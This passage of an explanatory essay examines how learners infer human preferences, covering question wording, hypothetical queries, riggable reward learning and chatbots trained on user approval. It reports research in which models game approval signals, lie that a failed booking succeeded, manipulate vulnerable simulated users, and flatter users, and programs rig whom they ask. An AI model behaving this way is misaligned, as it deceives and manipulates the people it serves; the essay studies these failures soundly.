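In a further experiment, people trained on the driving game and then compared clips from a new spaceship game with different rewards. Training on partial return carried over to the new game, but training on regret did not. The researchers suspect that the regret group was tired after learning both how to calculate regret and how to play a second game. That group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), compared with 1.2 for the partial return group. They also felt less able to calculate what they had been taught.

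Fatigue may not be the whole explanation, since 2.4 is still close to the easy end of the scale. The control group's answers already fitted regret fairly well, which left less room for improvement. Training on regret led to better driving in the new game, even though the answers didn't fit regret any better.

The control group in the rewording experiment was asked "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead moved answers slightly towards partial return, while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no significant difference. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider both the points in the clip and where the van ended up, including any luck. The only significant shift was towards regret, which leaves luck out. So a designer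 can change people's answers by rewording the question, but can't be sure in which direction.

The results of every experiment except the first are less certain than the p-values suggest. The statistical tests compared hundreds of individual answers from only nine or ten people per group, so one or two unusual participants could have had a large effect.

### Why consistency checks miss the problem

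Repeating a question can show that someone has no view, but not that they understood the question differently. If the person who watches the cup always picks path B, each answer raises the coffee robot's estimate of the probability that they want it to come close. After five answers, the estimate is 99.8%, although none of the answers was about distance.

Ghafouri and colleagues give an example from language model training. When a company asks people which reply is more helpful, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Someone who always chooses the more informative reply can pass every test of consistency, because their answers reflect a real preference. Psychologists call this problem measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people.

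A company's response to disagreement among annotators should depend on the cause. If annotators want different things from a chatbot, it may make sense to train the model to treat them differently. If they merely understand "helpful" differently, the company should rewrite the question. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend statistical methods for finding questions that work differently in different groups, or interviews about how people understood the instructions. The statistical methods won't reveal a misunderstanding that everyone shares, but asking people to explain themselves sometimes will, as it did with the antibacterial soap.

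### Fitting the person to the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that training people changes how they express their preferences but not the preferences themselves. They had taught everyone the same rewards, so they could compare what the learner inferred with the right answer. A company training a chatbot or a household robot has no such answer. If training people also changed what they wanted, or persuaded them to leave out something they cared about, it might go unnoticed.

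The participants' opinions give critics some support. Those who had learned partial return rated how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better, and their average was 4.2 out of 7. Those who had learned regret gave the corresponding rule an average of 6.3. People who followed the partial return rule gave answers that fitted the learner's formula, but many of them evidently had reservations about the rule.

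A defender of training can reply that these answers are still useful if the learner knows which question people were answering. Someone who picks the path with the higher score so far shows how much they think a coin is worth, even if they would have driven differently. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of answer. A learner can infer from answers based on partial return that winning the lottery is better than losing it, and from answers based on regret that buying a ticket is a bad idea.

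This reply is less convincing when the instruction is to focus on one feature, as in Merker and colleagues' study. The robot asks about distance to learn how much the person cares about it, and asking may lead them to give distance more weight than they otherwise would. The model assumes that an explanation changes which features people consider, but not how much they care about them. The study didn't test that assumption for people's own wishes, because the participants had been told what to want.

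Training also depends on the respondent's ability to learn from it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recruited fluent English speakers for their training and rewording experiments, and replaced those who failed the checks. A company with thousands of annotators can also replace those who fail, although its model will then reflect only the preferences of those who passed. A robot that looks after one person can't replace that person with someone else if they don't understand its questions.

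## Do answers about hypothetical situations show what someone wants?

A respondent who understands a query may still have to judge something that has never happened to them. Learners can't avoid such queries when the real situation is too rare or dangerous to wait for. A program that learns only from experience has to crash before it can learn that crashing is bad. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained a standard program in a simulated arena with a cliff edge. Even in the best case, it fell off more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. A household robot that carries knives can't learn this way, so somebody has to judge its behaviour before it acts.

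How much the respondent has to imagine depends on how the learner presents the query.

| What the respondent gets | What they have to imagine |
|---|---|
| Two movements by a real robot in the same room | What it would be like to live with each one |
| A video from a simulator | Also, how the movement would look and feel in real life |
| Arrows drawn on a picture of the scene | Also, the movement itself |
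| A description of a world nobody has seen | Everything, including whatever the description leaves out |

### Judging behaviour before it happens

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, a method in which a learner makes up behaviour and asks a user to label it. The learner first watches a program explore, often at random, and trains a model to predict what each action leads to. It uses this model as a simulator to compose short trajectories, and the user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. The learner then fits a reward function to the labels and composes new trajectories, repeating this until the user is satisfied with what it has learned. It acts in the real environment only after that.

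The learner composes four kinds of trajectory:

- Some are trajectories it is unsure about, because several neural networks trained on the same labels disagree about them.
- Some are trajectories it expects the user to like. If the user labels one of these as neutral or unsafe, the learner has found a mistake that it would otherwise have acted on.
- Some are trajectories it expects the user to hate, because ordinary experience contains few examples of danger.
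- Some are simply unlike anything the user has labelled so far.

An unrestricted search would produce images that no person could make sense of. ReQueST therefore scores each candidate trajectory by

usefulness + λ × log(probability of the trajectory under the learned model)

where λ sets how much realism counts. At λ = 0 the learner may show physically impossible events, and a large λ keeps it close to what could really happen.

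One test was a flat map with a goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. During training, the program started in the lower left corner and almost never came near the trap. The demonstrations it began with led up and to the right, so the learner at first predicted that going even further in that direction would be better. ReQueST generated queries about points in the far corner, and the user's labels corrected the error. When Reddy and colleagues started the program in the upper right corner, it always avoided the trap. Programs whose queries covered only behaviour they had tried failed 75% of the time.

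The researchers designed this test to favour imagined behaviour. When they tested the program from its usual starting point, ReQueST did no better than the other methods, and sometimes worse. The test also replaced human users with a formula, which can label any trajectory, however strange. In a car racing game, the search at first produced trajectories that Reddy and colleagues found incomprehensible, and the method worked best when they allowed only realistic ones. They add that people may be unable to judge behaviour with distant consequences, such as managing a city's public transport or a long course of drug treatment.

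Rahtz and colleagues tried ReQueST with real people in their arena, where the program had to collect apples. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena so that the learner could model it. Judging the imagined behaviour took only ten hours. For each short clip, a contractor drew a curve showing how well things were going at every moment. The program trained this way collected two of the three apples on average, while the standard program collected all three. But training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard training, and the falls that did occur were all contractors' mistakes while exploring.

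This shows that people can recognise danger in synthesised video. It provides little evidence about whether they can judge their own wishes from it, because the contractors had instructions to draw the curve according to the distance to the nearest apple and to mark the edge as bad. Rahtz and colleagues also point out that some dangers come without warning. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor is safe until it lets go, so there may be no near miss to learn from. They suggest that a learner could practise with plastic cups, in the hope that what it learns carries over to porcelain ones.

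A recent successor to ReQueST, *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), lets people create the hypothetical situations themselves. The user drives a car around a learned simulator for a few minutes, deliberately going onto the grass or into other cars. The learner cuts these drives into clips, and the user compares pairs of them. Users don't have to wait through ReQueST's slow search for new trajectories, and they get some experience of the simulated world before they judge it.

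The user also says whether each clip is safe. With the weights the researchers suggest, a safe clip that beats an unsafe one gets a label of 1, while a safe clip that beats another safe clip gets only 0.75. A label of 0.75 sets a modest target for the gap in reward between the clips, while a label of 1 pushes the gap as wide as the training allows. In experiments with real users, adding these reasons could make the car significantly safer, but sometimes worsened its driving performance or another kind of safety. The researchers' choice of weights sets the size of the safety bonus, and the users never said how much speed they would give up for safety.

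### Changing the setting

ReQueST generates hypothetical behaviour, but a learner can also generate the environment where it happens. Suppose a delivery robot needs to learn whether its owner minds it driving over grass. If every route from the shop to the house is paved, asking the owner to compare two of them won't reveal this. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) describes a learner that can ask about the same streets with different surfaces.

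This was the first version of CRED, which runs one search inside another. The outer search proposes a setting, such as one where the shortest street is gravel. The inner search draws several very different reward functions from the learner's current belief and finds the best route under each. It then picks the pair of routes with the largest information gain. The outer search uses this result to propose a better setting, and the respondent sees only the best pair found. In tests with ten simulated users, CRED recovered the true reward function within about 15 queries, while the next best method needed about 25.

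The later study with 25 people compared CRED with two other ways of composing routes. Each person answered six queries per task with each method. The researchers measured how closely the learned rewards correlated with the rewards they had told participants to express (1 is a perfect correlation).

| Method | Avoiding electronics on a table | Avoiding asphalt on a delivery | "It was easy to choose" (1–7) |
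|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 6.0 |
| Random movements in random settings | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4.5 |
| Movements based on the learner's best guess | 0.51 | 0.38 | 5.0 |

All figures are medians. The difference between CRED and random movements on the table task was not statistically significant. On the delivery task, random routes did about as well as CRED in simulation but worse with real people. *CRED* attributes this to routes that were hard to interpret, partly because they didn't have to reach the destination. A simulated user can identify a route's features just as easily when the route makes no sense, but a person has to work out what the robot is trying to do.

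Someone who is asked about their own street, with grass in place of the asphalt, also has to set aside what they know about it, such as how busy it gets or where the children play. This study didn't test that demand, because its participants had no connection with the streets on the screen.

### One-step hypotheticals

A verbal description can cover situations that no simulator can. For example, a learner could ask whether a newly discovered tribe of living Neanderthals should have human rights. Few people have a ready answer, but most can imagine the case and form a view. Stuart Armstrong's *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (2019) discusses what a learner could do with such questions.

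A one-step hypothetical is a short intervention, such as a question from a friend, an email or something on television, that leads someone to imagine a new situation and judge it. The person doesn't have to reply, because only the judgement matters. That judgement is a partial preference, which ranks one imagined situation above another and leaves the rest of the world unspecified, as in "This painting is better than that one." People have very few partial preferences in mind at any moment, but the right question can bring up many more.

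Some answers combine several partial preferences. Suppose a fire threatens a medieval relic, and ten firefighters could save it at a 10% risk that all of them die. One person immediately says that no object is worth a life. Another calculates that the expected loss is one life, and weighs the relic's importance to believers and historians against the firefighters' youth and acceptance of risk. Both may say "don't go in", but only the second would change their answer if the risk were lower. A learner that receives only the answer can't tell the two people apart.

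In this scheme, the learner tries to estimate a map from interventions to judgements. For a given week, the map contains what the person would think in response to each possible question if it were the first they received. The questions are short, and each is treated as the first, to limit how much the learner can change the person's values instead of learning them. Nobody could ask all of these questions, so the learner has to infer most of the map from a few answers and whatever else it knows.

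Armstrong gives the example of a person asked to price a small violin. In theory, the learner knows what price they would give at any time of day and under any wording of the question. The prices vary widely, with an average of about 5.5, but they aren't random. They depend on whether the person is asked in the morning, at midday or in the evening, and on whether the question mentions, truthfully, that the violin is handmade.

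The learner could take the average, or it could give the evening prices more weight because there are fewer of them, which would raise the estimate a little. It could also try to find out which of these answers the person would stand by. They may value craftsmanship deeply, or the word "handmade" may just have given them a brief pleasant feeling. Armstrong thinks the choice should depend on the person's meta-preferences, their preferences about their own preferences.

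In practice, the learner gets only one or two answers before, according to Armstrong, the questions change the person's attitude to the violin and taint further answers. He suggests learning the pattern from other objects. Suppose the learner has seen this person price many things, and knows that their prices are 20% higher in the evening and 10% higher for anything described as handmade. One evening the person prices the "handmade violin" at 6.60. Dividing by 1.2 and by 1.1 gives 5.00, the price they would probably have given in the morning for a plain "violin". This works only if people value violins roughly as they value other things. It also doesn't settle whether 5.00 or 6.60 is the better estimate of what the person wants.

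A commenter on the example asked whether the later answers are really the tainted ones, since people's opinions usually improve when they think for longer. The kidney studies left the same question open.

Critics can also object that people construct these preferences when asked. Armstrong accepts that this will sometimes happen, and that answers to unfamiliar questions will contradict one another more often than answers to familiar ones, but treats the contradictions as evidence. If someone names a higher price whenever they hear "handmade", the learner has found out something about them that a single consistent price would have hidden. This is a good reply when the learner can detect such a pattern. But if it has two conflicting answers about Neanderthals, and no similar questions to compare them with, it can't tell whether the wording, the time of day or chance caused the conflict.

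### What people say they would pay

Researchers can check hypothetical answers when the situation is cheap and safe enough to create. Economists have done this many times by asking some people what they would pay for something and having others actually pay. Schmidt and Bijmolt define the difference between the two amounts as hypothetical bias in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*.

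People usually overstate what they would pay, but reviews disagree about how much.

- Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, collected 83 comparisons from 28 studies. In the median comparison, the hypothetical amount was 1.35 times the real one.
- *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* uses 462 observations from 87 studies and puts the overstatement at a factor of two.
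- *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* covers 159 comparisons from 50 papers, in which hypothetical amounts were 3.2 times as high on average.

The reviews' results can differ widely because they cover different studies and use different statistics, and a few comparisons show very large gaps. If five studies found ratios of 1, 1.2, 1.35, 2 and 10, their median would be 1.35 and their mean 3.1. Murphy and colleagues report a strong skew of this kind.

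If people overstated every amount by the same factor, it would matter little to a learner that only asks which of two options someone prefers, because the option they valued more would still rank higher. Uneven overstatement is the bigger problem because it can reverse the ranking. Suppose someone would really pay £10 for a better kettle and £5 to protect a wood. If they overstate the first by a factor of 1.2 and the second by a factor of 3, they will say £12 and £15, and the learner will wrongly conclude that they value protecting the wood more.

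### What people say they would do

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, tested whether people would let someone else suffer for money. Each participant received £20 and faced 20 rounds. In each round they could spend up to £1 to weaken an electric shock to a stranger, and the full £1 cancelled it. At the end, a random multiplier could raise the money they had kept to as much as £200. They watched the shocks on a recorded video that they thought was live. Another group read a short description of the experiment and said what they would do.

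The 20 people who made the choice for real kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept some money. The 26 who imagined it said they would keep £1.53 on average, and only 7% said they would keep any. The difference is about two standard deviations (d = 2.05), which is very large for a psychology experiment. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74% predicted that participants would keep less when the shocks were real.

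The format of the question probably explains part of the gap. The written version asked whether people would spend their £20 to stop the shocks or keep the money. Its results are consistent with two of the 26 people keeping all £20 and everyone else keeping nothing. The other group could compromise in each round, and on average they spent 37p of each pound. In a second study, as FeldmanHall and colleagues added detail to the imaginary version, the answers moved step by step towards what people did in the real one. This suggests that people can judge a hypothetical case better when they have less to fill in for themselves.

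Real behaviour can differ from hypothetical answers without being more selfish or less principled. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, showed 192 students two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. After 20 seconds, the five mice would get a painful shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. (No mouse received a shock.) Another 83 students read about the same situation and said whether they would press the button. They were twice as likely to choose not to press it as the students who faced real mice.

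A week or two earlier, the first group had also answered ten imaginary dilemmas, mostly about human lives. Their answers didn't predict who would press the button. But among the students who pressed it, those who had favoured saving the greater number in the imaginary cases acted faster and reported less doubt and discomfort, according to the British Psychological Society's *Psychology’s favourite moral thought experiment doesn’t predict real-world behaviour*.

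This is weaker evidence against hypothetical questions than it may seem, because the earlier questions weren't about mice. In their commentary *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford note that the experiment changed both the victims and the harm. Someone may sincerely refuse to sacrifice one person to save five others, yet see nothing wrong with sacrificing a mouse.

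A later experiment, described in *Beyond Hypotheticals* (2024), used human victims. Its 438 participants could either let two people receive real, mildly painful electric shocks or shock a third person instead. Here, answers to standard imaginary dilemmas did predict behaviour, though only moderately, according to *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, another account of this research. Participants faced the choice twice, and about a third switched the second time, mostly to share the pain out fairly. A learner that treated the two choices as answers to the same question would classify these people as inconsistent. But they may have wanted fairness all along, which a question about a single choice couldn't reveal.

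The term "hypothetical bias" suggests that real behaviour shows what people want and hypothetical answers get it wrong, which is a reasonable assumption for a shop predicting sales but less clearly so for a learner meant to help someone. The people who kept £12.52 may have given in to temptation, like the walker who passes the donut shop, and they might prefer a machine that acts on what they said they would do. But hypothetical generosity costs nothing, so the answers may show only how people like to see themselves. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and a learner that has both an answer and an action still needs an assumption about which to trust.

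### What a hypothetical query asks of the respondent

The respondent first has to imagine the hypothetical situation, including details that affect the answer. A video clip or simulator session supplies many of these details. Two people given only a verbal description may picture different things and so answer different questions.

People answering hypothetical questions also have to keep the imagined case separate from the present. Someone who has just eaten may say they wouldn't want a snack on a long journey, because they are going by how they feel now, and the learner will record this as a wish about the journey. Likewise, someone asked to suppose that a robot is bringing a knife should not come away believing that it is.

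Finally, they have to forecast their own reaction, and people are often bad at this. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* discusses the "hot/cold empathy gap", in which people who are calm misjudge the effect that strong feelings will have on their preferences and behaviour. They probably don't notice the error, so asking how confident they are may not help. A patient who writes down how doctors should treat them in a future illness relies on the same kind of forecast.

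Designers can make the first two tasks easier with better pictures and clearer wording, but a picture doesn't produce the feeling of being there. Someone who watches a clip of a robot carrying a knife past a chair can see exactly how close it comes and still not know whether they would flinch if they were sitting there. The robot could carry a plastic knife past the person in a real chair, much as Rahtz and colleagues would practise with plastic cups, so that the person would only have to imagine the real blade.

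## Can the learner change the answer by asking?

Someone who sits in a chair while a robot carries a plastic knife past may become more relaxed about robots, or more nervous. The test was meant to find out what the person wanted, but it may have changed what they want.

Suppose the coffee robot asks someone whether it should bring the cup close. If they already have a view and report it, the robot discovers an existing preference. If they dislike the idea but say yes because the robot asked politely, the question has distorted their answer without changing their preference. If they didn't mind until the robot mentioned that the coffee was scalding, and mind from then on, the question has changed their preference.

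The robot can't distinguish these cases from a single answer. Asking again a week later in neutral words may help, since a polite yes should then turn into a no, while a real change should last. With a constructed preference, there may be no earlier wish to compare the answer with.

### When one answer pays better

Badly worded questions are usually accidental, but a learner may also have a reason to choose one. Suppose the coffee robot can do its job quickly if the person wants it close, and gets a reward of 10. If they want distance, it has to take a slow detour and gets only 2. The robot treats the person's answer as settling which they want.

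The robot can ask "Shall I bring your coffee right over?", and 70% of people say yes. Or it can ask "Do you want me to carry hot coffee close to you?", and 30% say yes. The expected rewards are

friendly wording: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6

alarming wording: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4

A robot that maximises its reward will therefore use the friendly wording with everyone. The calculation includes how often people say yes, but not what they want.

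A learner that only seeks information has no such motive. Information gain depends on the probabilities of the answers, not on the 10 and the 2. A 70:30 split is as uncertain as a 30:70 split, so a robot that takes answers at face value would score both wordings at 0.88 bits. The motive returns if the same program also receives rewards that depend on what it concludes, or if an engineer keeps whichever wording leads to higher rewards. It can also return if the robot is rewarded for being certain about what the person wants after the conversation, because a question that persuades everyone to want the same thing would then score very well.

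A better choice model can also remove the motive. Suppose half of all people want the robot close. Of those people, 90% say yes to the friendly wording and 50% say yes to the alarming one. Among people who want distance, the figures are 50% and 10%. A robot whose choice model includes these rates can use Bayes' rule to correct for the wording.

| | Friendly wording | Alarming wording |
|---|---|---|
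| Chance of a yes | 70% | 30% |
| Belief in "wants it close" after a yes | 64% | 83% |
| Belief in "wants it close" after a no | 17% | 36% |
| Average belief afterwards | 50% | 50% |

A yes to the friendly wording is now weaker evidence, and a no is stronger evidence. If the robot weights the two rewards by its belief, either wording has an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, so the robot gains nothing by choosing the friendly one.

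This works only if the wording distorts what people report. If the friendly wording actually makes 70% of people want the robot close, their answers are true and need no correction. For a robot that serves whatever people want after the conversation, the comparison is again 7.6 against 4.4.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give a general account of this problem in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They study programs that learn a reward function while trying to score well on it. They define a learning process as any rule that assigns a probability to each reward function based on everything the program has done and observed. They call the process riggable if acting differently can change the conclusion the program expects to reach on average.

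An unriggable process obeys a principle called conservation of expected evidence. Before someone looks at evidence, the average of the beliefs they might hold afterwards must equal their current belief. If they expect to end up more confident, they should already be more confident. In the table above, the average stays at 50% under both wordings. For the robot that takes answers at face value, the average is 70% under one wording and 30% under the other, so its learning process is riggable.

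Armstrong and colleagues also define a stricter condition. A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the program can discover but not alter. Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking earns a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. What the child can get away with depends on what it knows about its parents:

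- If the parents agree, and the child doesn't know on which career, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
- If each parent is equally likely to name either career, regardless of what the other would say, the process is unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks. But the child can still influence the result. When the parents disagree, its choice of parent decides its career.
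- If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", the process is riggable, and the child picks its own career by picking a parent.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The reverse holds for expected conclusions if the set of possible worlds is large enough. Otherwise, an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a program that will play white or black in a chess game, depending on a coin toss, with the aim of winning. Before the toss, it can swap the aims so that it has to make its opponent win. Each aim, a white win or a black win, still has a 50% chance, but the program will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

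They then trained simple programs on a small grid with the father one square west, the mother two squares east, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. For comparison, they trained other programs to follow whatever the mother would say if asked, and treated her answer as correct.

When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the riggable program walked to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, then walked back for the money. It scored 9.5, while the comparison program went straight to the money and scored 9.9. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the riggable program asked neither. Until it asked, its rule gave banking a 50% chance of being right, so it took the money, for an expected reward of 4.9. By the mother's standard it scored −0.1, when it could have scored 0.9. When all combinations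 of answers were equally likely, the program asked the father because he was nearer. Its expected reward was 5.2, but by the mother's standard it earned only 2.45 on average.

A riggable program may accept a penalty to rig the answer. If asking the mother loses it a point, a program that can predict both answers still asks her, because it then scores 9 rather than 1. It does so even though the penalty makes asking her the worse choice for both a banker and a doctor.

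Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy based on what would have happened without the program. If someone tells a machine to follow the instructions that will be in an envelope in an hour, the machine can write them itself. If it must instead follow the instructions that would have been there had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by forging a note. The coffee robot would have to work out what the person would have answered if someone else had asked in neutral words. It can only estimate that answer, since nobody ever gives it.

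Armstrong and colleagues say that this remedy requires designers to get much more right in advance, because any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. An earlier post, *Reward function learning the learning process*, suggests that a little rigging may be worth accepting for other advantages. It also warns that an uninfluenceable process may learn the wrong thing. In its example, a robot can ask either an adult or an infant, and the infant answers at random. The rules "do what the infant says" and "do the opposite of what the adult says" can both be just as uninfluenceable as "do what the adult says". The condition also doesn't protect the person in other ways. A robot with a fixed instruction to make its owner smile has nothing to rig, but it still has a reason to drug the owner's coffee.

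### Systems trained on approval

When a chatbot is trained on users' reactions, each of its replies works as an implicit query, and the user's thumbs-up or silence is the answer. The reply can also influence that answer. Training makes the kinds of replies users approved of more common, so the chatbot can end up tailoring its replies to get approval without anyone intending it.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of its chatbot partly on the heart reactions that users can leave on a message. In a live test, the version trained hardest for hearts received 28% more of them, though hearts remained rare, rising from about 0.1% of messages to 0.128%. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%, and in some cases it said goodbye in every reply while the user kept writing. Users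 tend to leave a heart when they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one.

OpenAI had a more serious failure in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) blames a combination of changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data that probably amplified the problem. A few expert testers had felt that something was off, but the company released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it. It began to withdraw the update three days later. Both the training and the staff's decision to release the update favoured the version that got more approval from users.

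Neither case shows whether users' wishes changed or only their reactions. Simulations make it easier to see what a system has learned. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users. In one task, a chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. The chatbot learned to lie that the booking had succeeded, which distorts the user's report. It also learned to talk users out of the trip, an attempt to change what they want.

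In another task, a chatbot acted as a therapist. Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits, it learned to recognise them from hints in their descriptions and encourage those habits, while behaving well with everyone else. Average approval would not reveal this, and the usual tests for flattery and toxicity often missed it. Using another language model to filter bad conversations out of the training data helped in some tasks, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Williams and colleagues designed the vulnerable users to be easy to exploit, so the results show that training can produce this behaviour but don't estimate how many real people would reward it.

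Researchers disagree about how much of chatbots' flattery comes from training on preferences. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse when this training should increase flattery. Roughly, if replies that agree with the user get a higher learned reward on average than replies that don't, training on that reward will produce more agreement. They propose subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreement just large enough to stop the increase. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's comparison data in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred.

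But Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found in November that most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. They tested three openly documented models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After the stage in which they learn to imitate example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

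These findings are compatible. Shapira and colleagues describe a condition under which sycophancy grows, and it needn't hold for every dataset. Yang and colleagues studied training on published collections of comparisons, while Meta and OpenAI used reactions from their chatbots' users, who had a personal stake in being told they were right.

### Would people notice?

People often don't object when someone credits them with a choice they didn't make, which makes distorted answers more damaging. In choice blindness experiments, a researcher secretly swaps the option a person picked for another one, then asks why they picked the replacement. In the original study, which used photographs of faces, people noticed 13% of the swaps at the time.

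*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tried this with the comparisons used in RLHF. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. For four of these pairs, the next page showed the reply they had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to explain why. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people never objected. One of them had preferred a reply that explained why people call Lucifer the morning star, but then praised the other reply as "specific and accurate", although it said that Lucifer was a planet.

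The explanations suggest that people remembered more than the 91% implies. Only 21% of them clearly drew on the swapped reply, while 34.5% fitted the reply the person had chosen and 35.5% were too vague to tell. Nine people who had never objected described the trick when asked about it at the end. Wu argues that what people remembered makes no difference to a company, which sees only that nobody complained. But an ordinary annotation company records the first click, which the experiment left unchanged. The 91% is therefore not an error rate for preference data, though it does suggest that asking people to confirm their answers would be a poor safeguard.

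Participants also had little reason to care about the replies. They were paid to read unfamiliar text once, and neither reply would affect them afterwards. Wu cites an earlier experiment on moral opinions in which people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. The methods differ, but people may well be harder to fool about things that matter to them. Wu did not test whether participants came to prefer the replies they had defended, but in other experiments that Wu cites, false reports of people's choices seem to have changed their preferences. Swapping their choices between faces carried over into their later choices, and secretly reversing their answers about politics shifted how they intended to vote.

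Wu then tested language models, which companies increasingly use as judges in place of people. Fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 each compared 200 pairs of replies. When Wu calmly and falsely told them that they had picked the other reply, nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. Some had apparently just checked the claim against the reasons they had written. When their first answers gave no reasons, four of the fifteen accepted the false claim significantly more often, and for DeepSeek-R1 the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

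Pressure worked much better than a false claim. When Wu described a model's choice correctly but said, without giving an argument, that the other reply was much better and that it should reconsider, the median model switched 91% of the time. This median covers 13 models because a coding error spoiled the test for two others. Replacing human annotators with such judges would remove one way of influencing the answers and add another.

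The last experiment measured how much wrong answers damage a reward function. Wu took 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's public data, reversed some of the labels at random, and trained two reward models of different sizes. In the smaller model, the average gap in reward between the preferred and the rejected reply halved when 16% of the labels were wrong, and in the larger model it halved when 33% were. Accuracy, the share of new pairs that a model ranks as people did, changed little, falling by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed and by 4.5 with 30%.

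The two-option formula helps explain this. If a gap of 2 leads people to pick the better reply 88% of the time, reversing 16% of the labels at random lowers the figure to 76%, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.1. The gap has nearly halved, but the better reply still ranks higher, so a smaller gap doesn't always mean a worse ranking. Some rankings did change, however, and Wu checked the effect on the replies a system would choose. For each of 200 prompts, a reward model picked the best of up to 64 replies. When half the labels were wrong, its choices were no better than random, although the scores it gave them kept rising as the number of replies grew.

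Errors did most harm when they fell on close calls. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. This is worrying because people's answers in the kidney studies also changed most on close calls. The language models also accepted false claims more readily when their first preference was weak. But Wu reversed these labels deliberately, and nobody has measured how many real labels a persuasive question or reply would reverse.

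### Which version of the person counts?

If a learner changes what someone really wants, correcting the answer no longer helps, because the answer is true. The designer has to decide which wishes the learner should serve. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget that and order her fast food.

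In another example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see. The first one scores −100 by his standards at the time, but it turns him into someone who likes them, so each later one scores +100. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they come, the total becomes positive at the third theory, and from then on converting him scores better than leaving him alone. Bob's original standards would still have the system show him none, even though his new ones favour showing him more.

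Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a set, one for each state of mind the person could reach, and model how the machine affects which state the person is in. They then compare eight rules for choosing which of these reward functions to use when judging the machine's behaviour.

| Whose wishes count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The machine gains by making them easier to please |
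| The person's at the end | Their earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | The machine may hold them to wishes they would have outgrown |
| Those they would have had without the machine | The machine can't help them improve on these, and may still push them in bad directions |
| The person's at each moment, provided the machine doesn't affect how they develop | The machine may be able to do little or nothing |
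| The person's right now, ignoring the future | Clickbait still pays, and the machine can't plan |
| One version that the designer selects | Somebody has to decide which version is right |
| Every version, each of which must do at least as well as without the machine | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF for language models to the rule that counts a person's wishes at the end, because annotators judge a reply after reading it. A reply that persuades or flatters them can therefore influence its own rating. Going by a person's wishes at the start isn't safe either. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A machine acting on his original wishes would push him into it and keep him there. The rule that counts the wishes a person would have "without the machine" resembles the envelope that nobody tampered with.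 It has a similar drawback, since a tutor or therapist who never changes what people want isn't much use.

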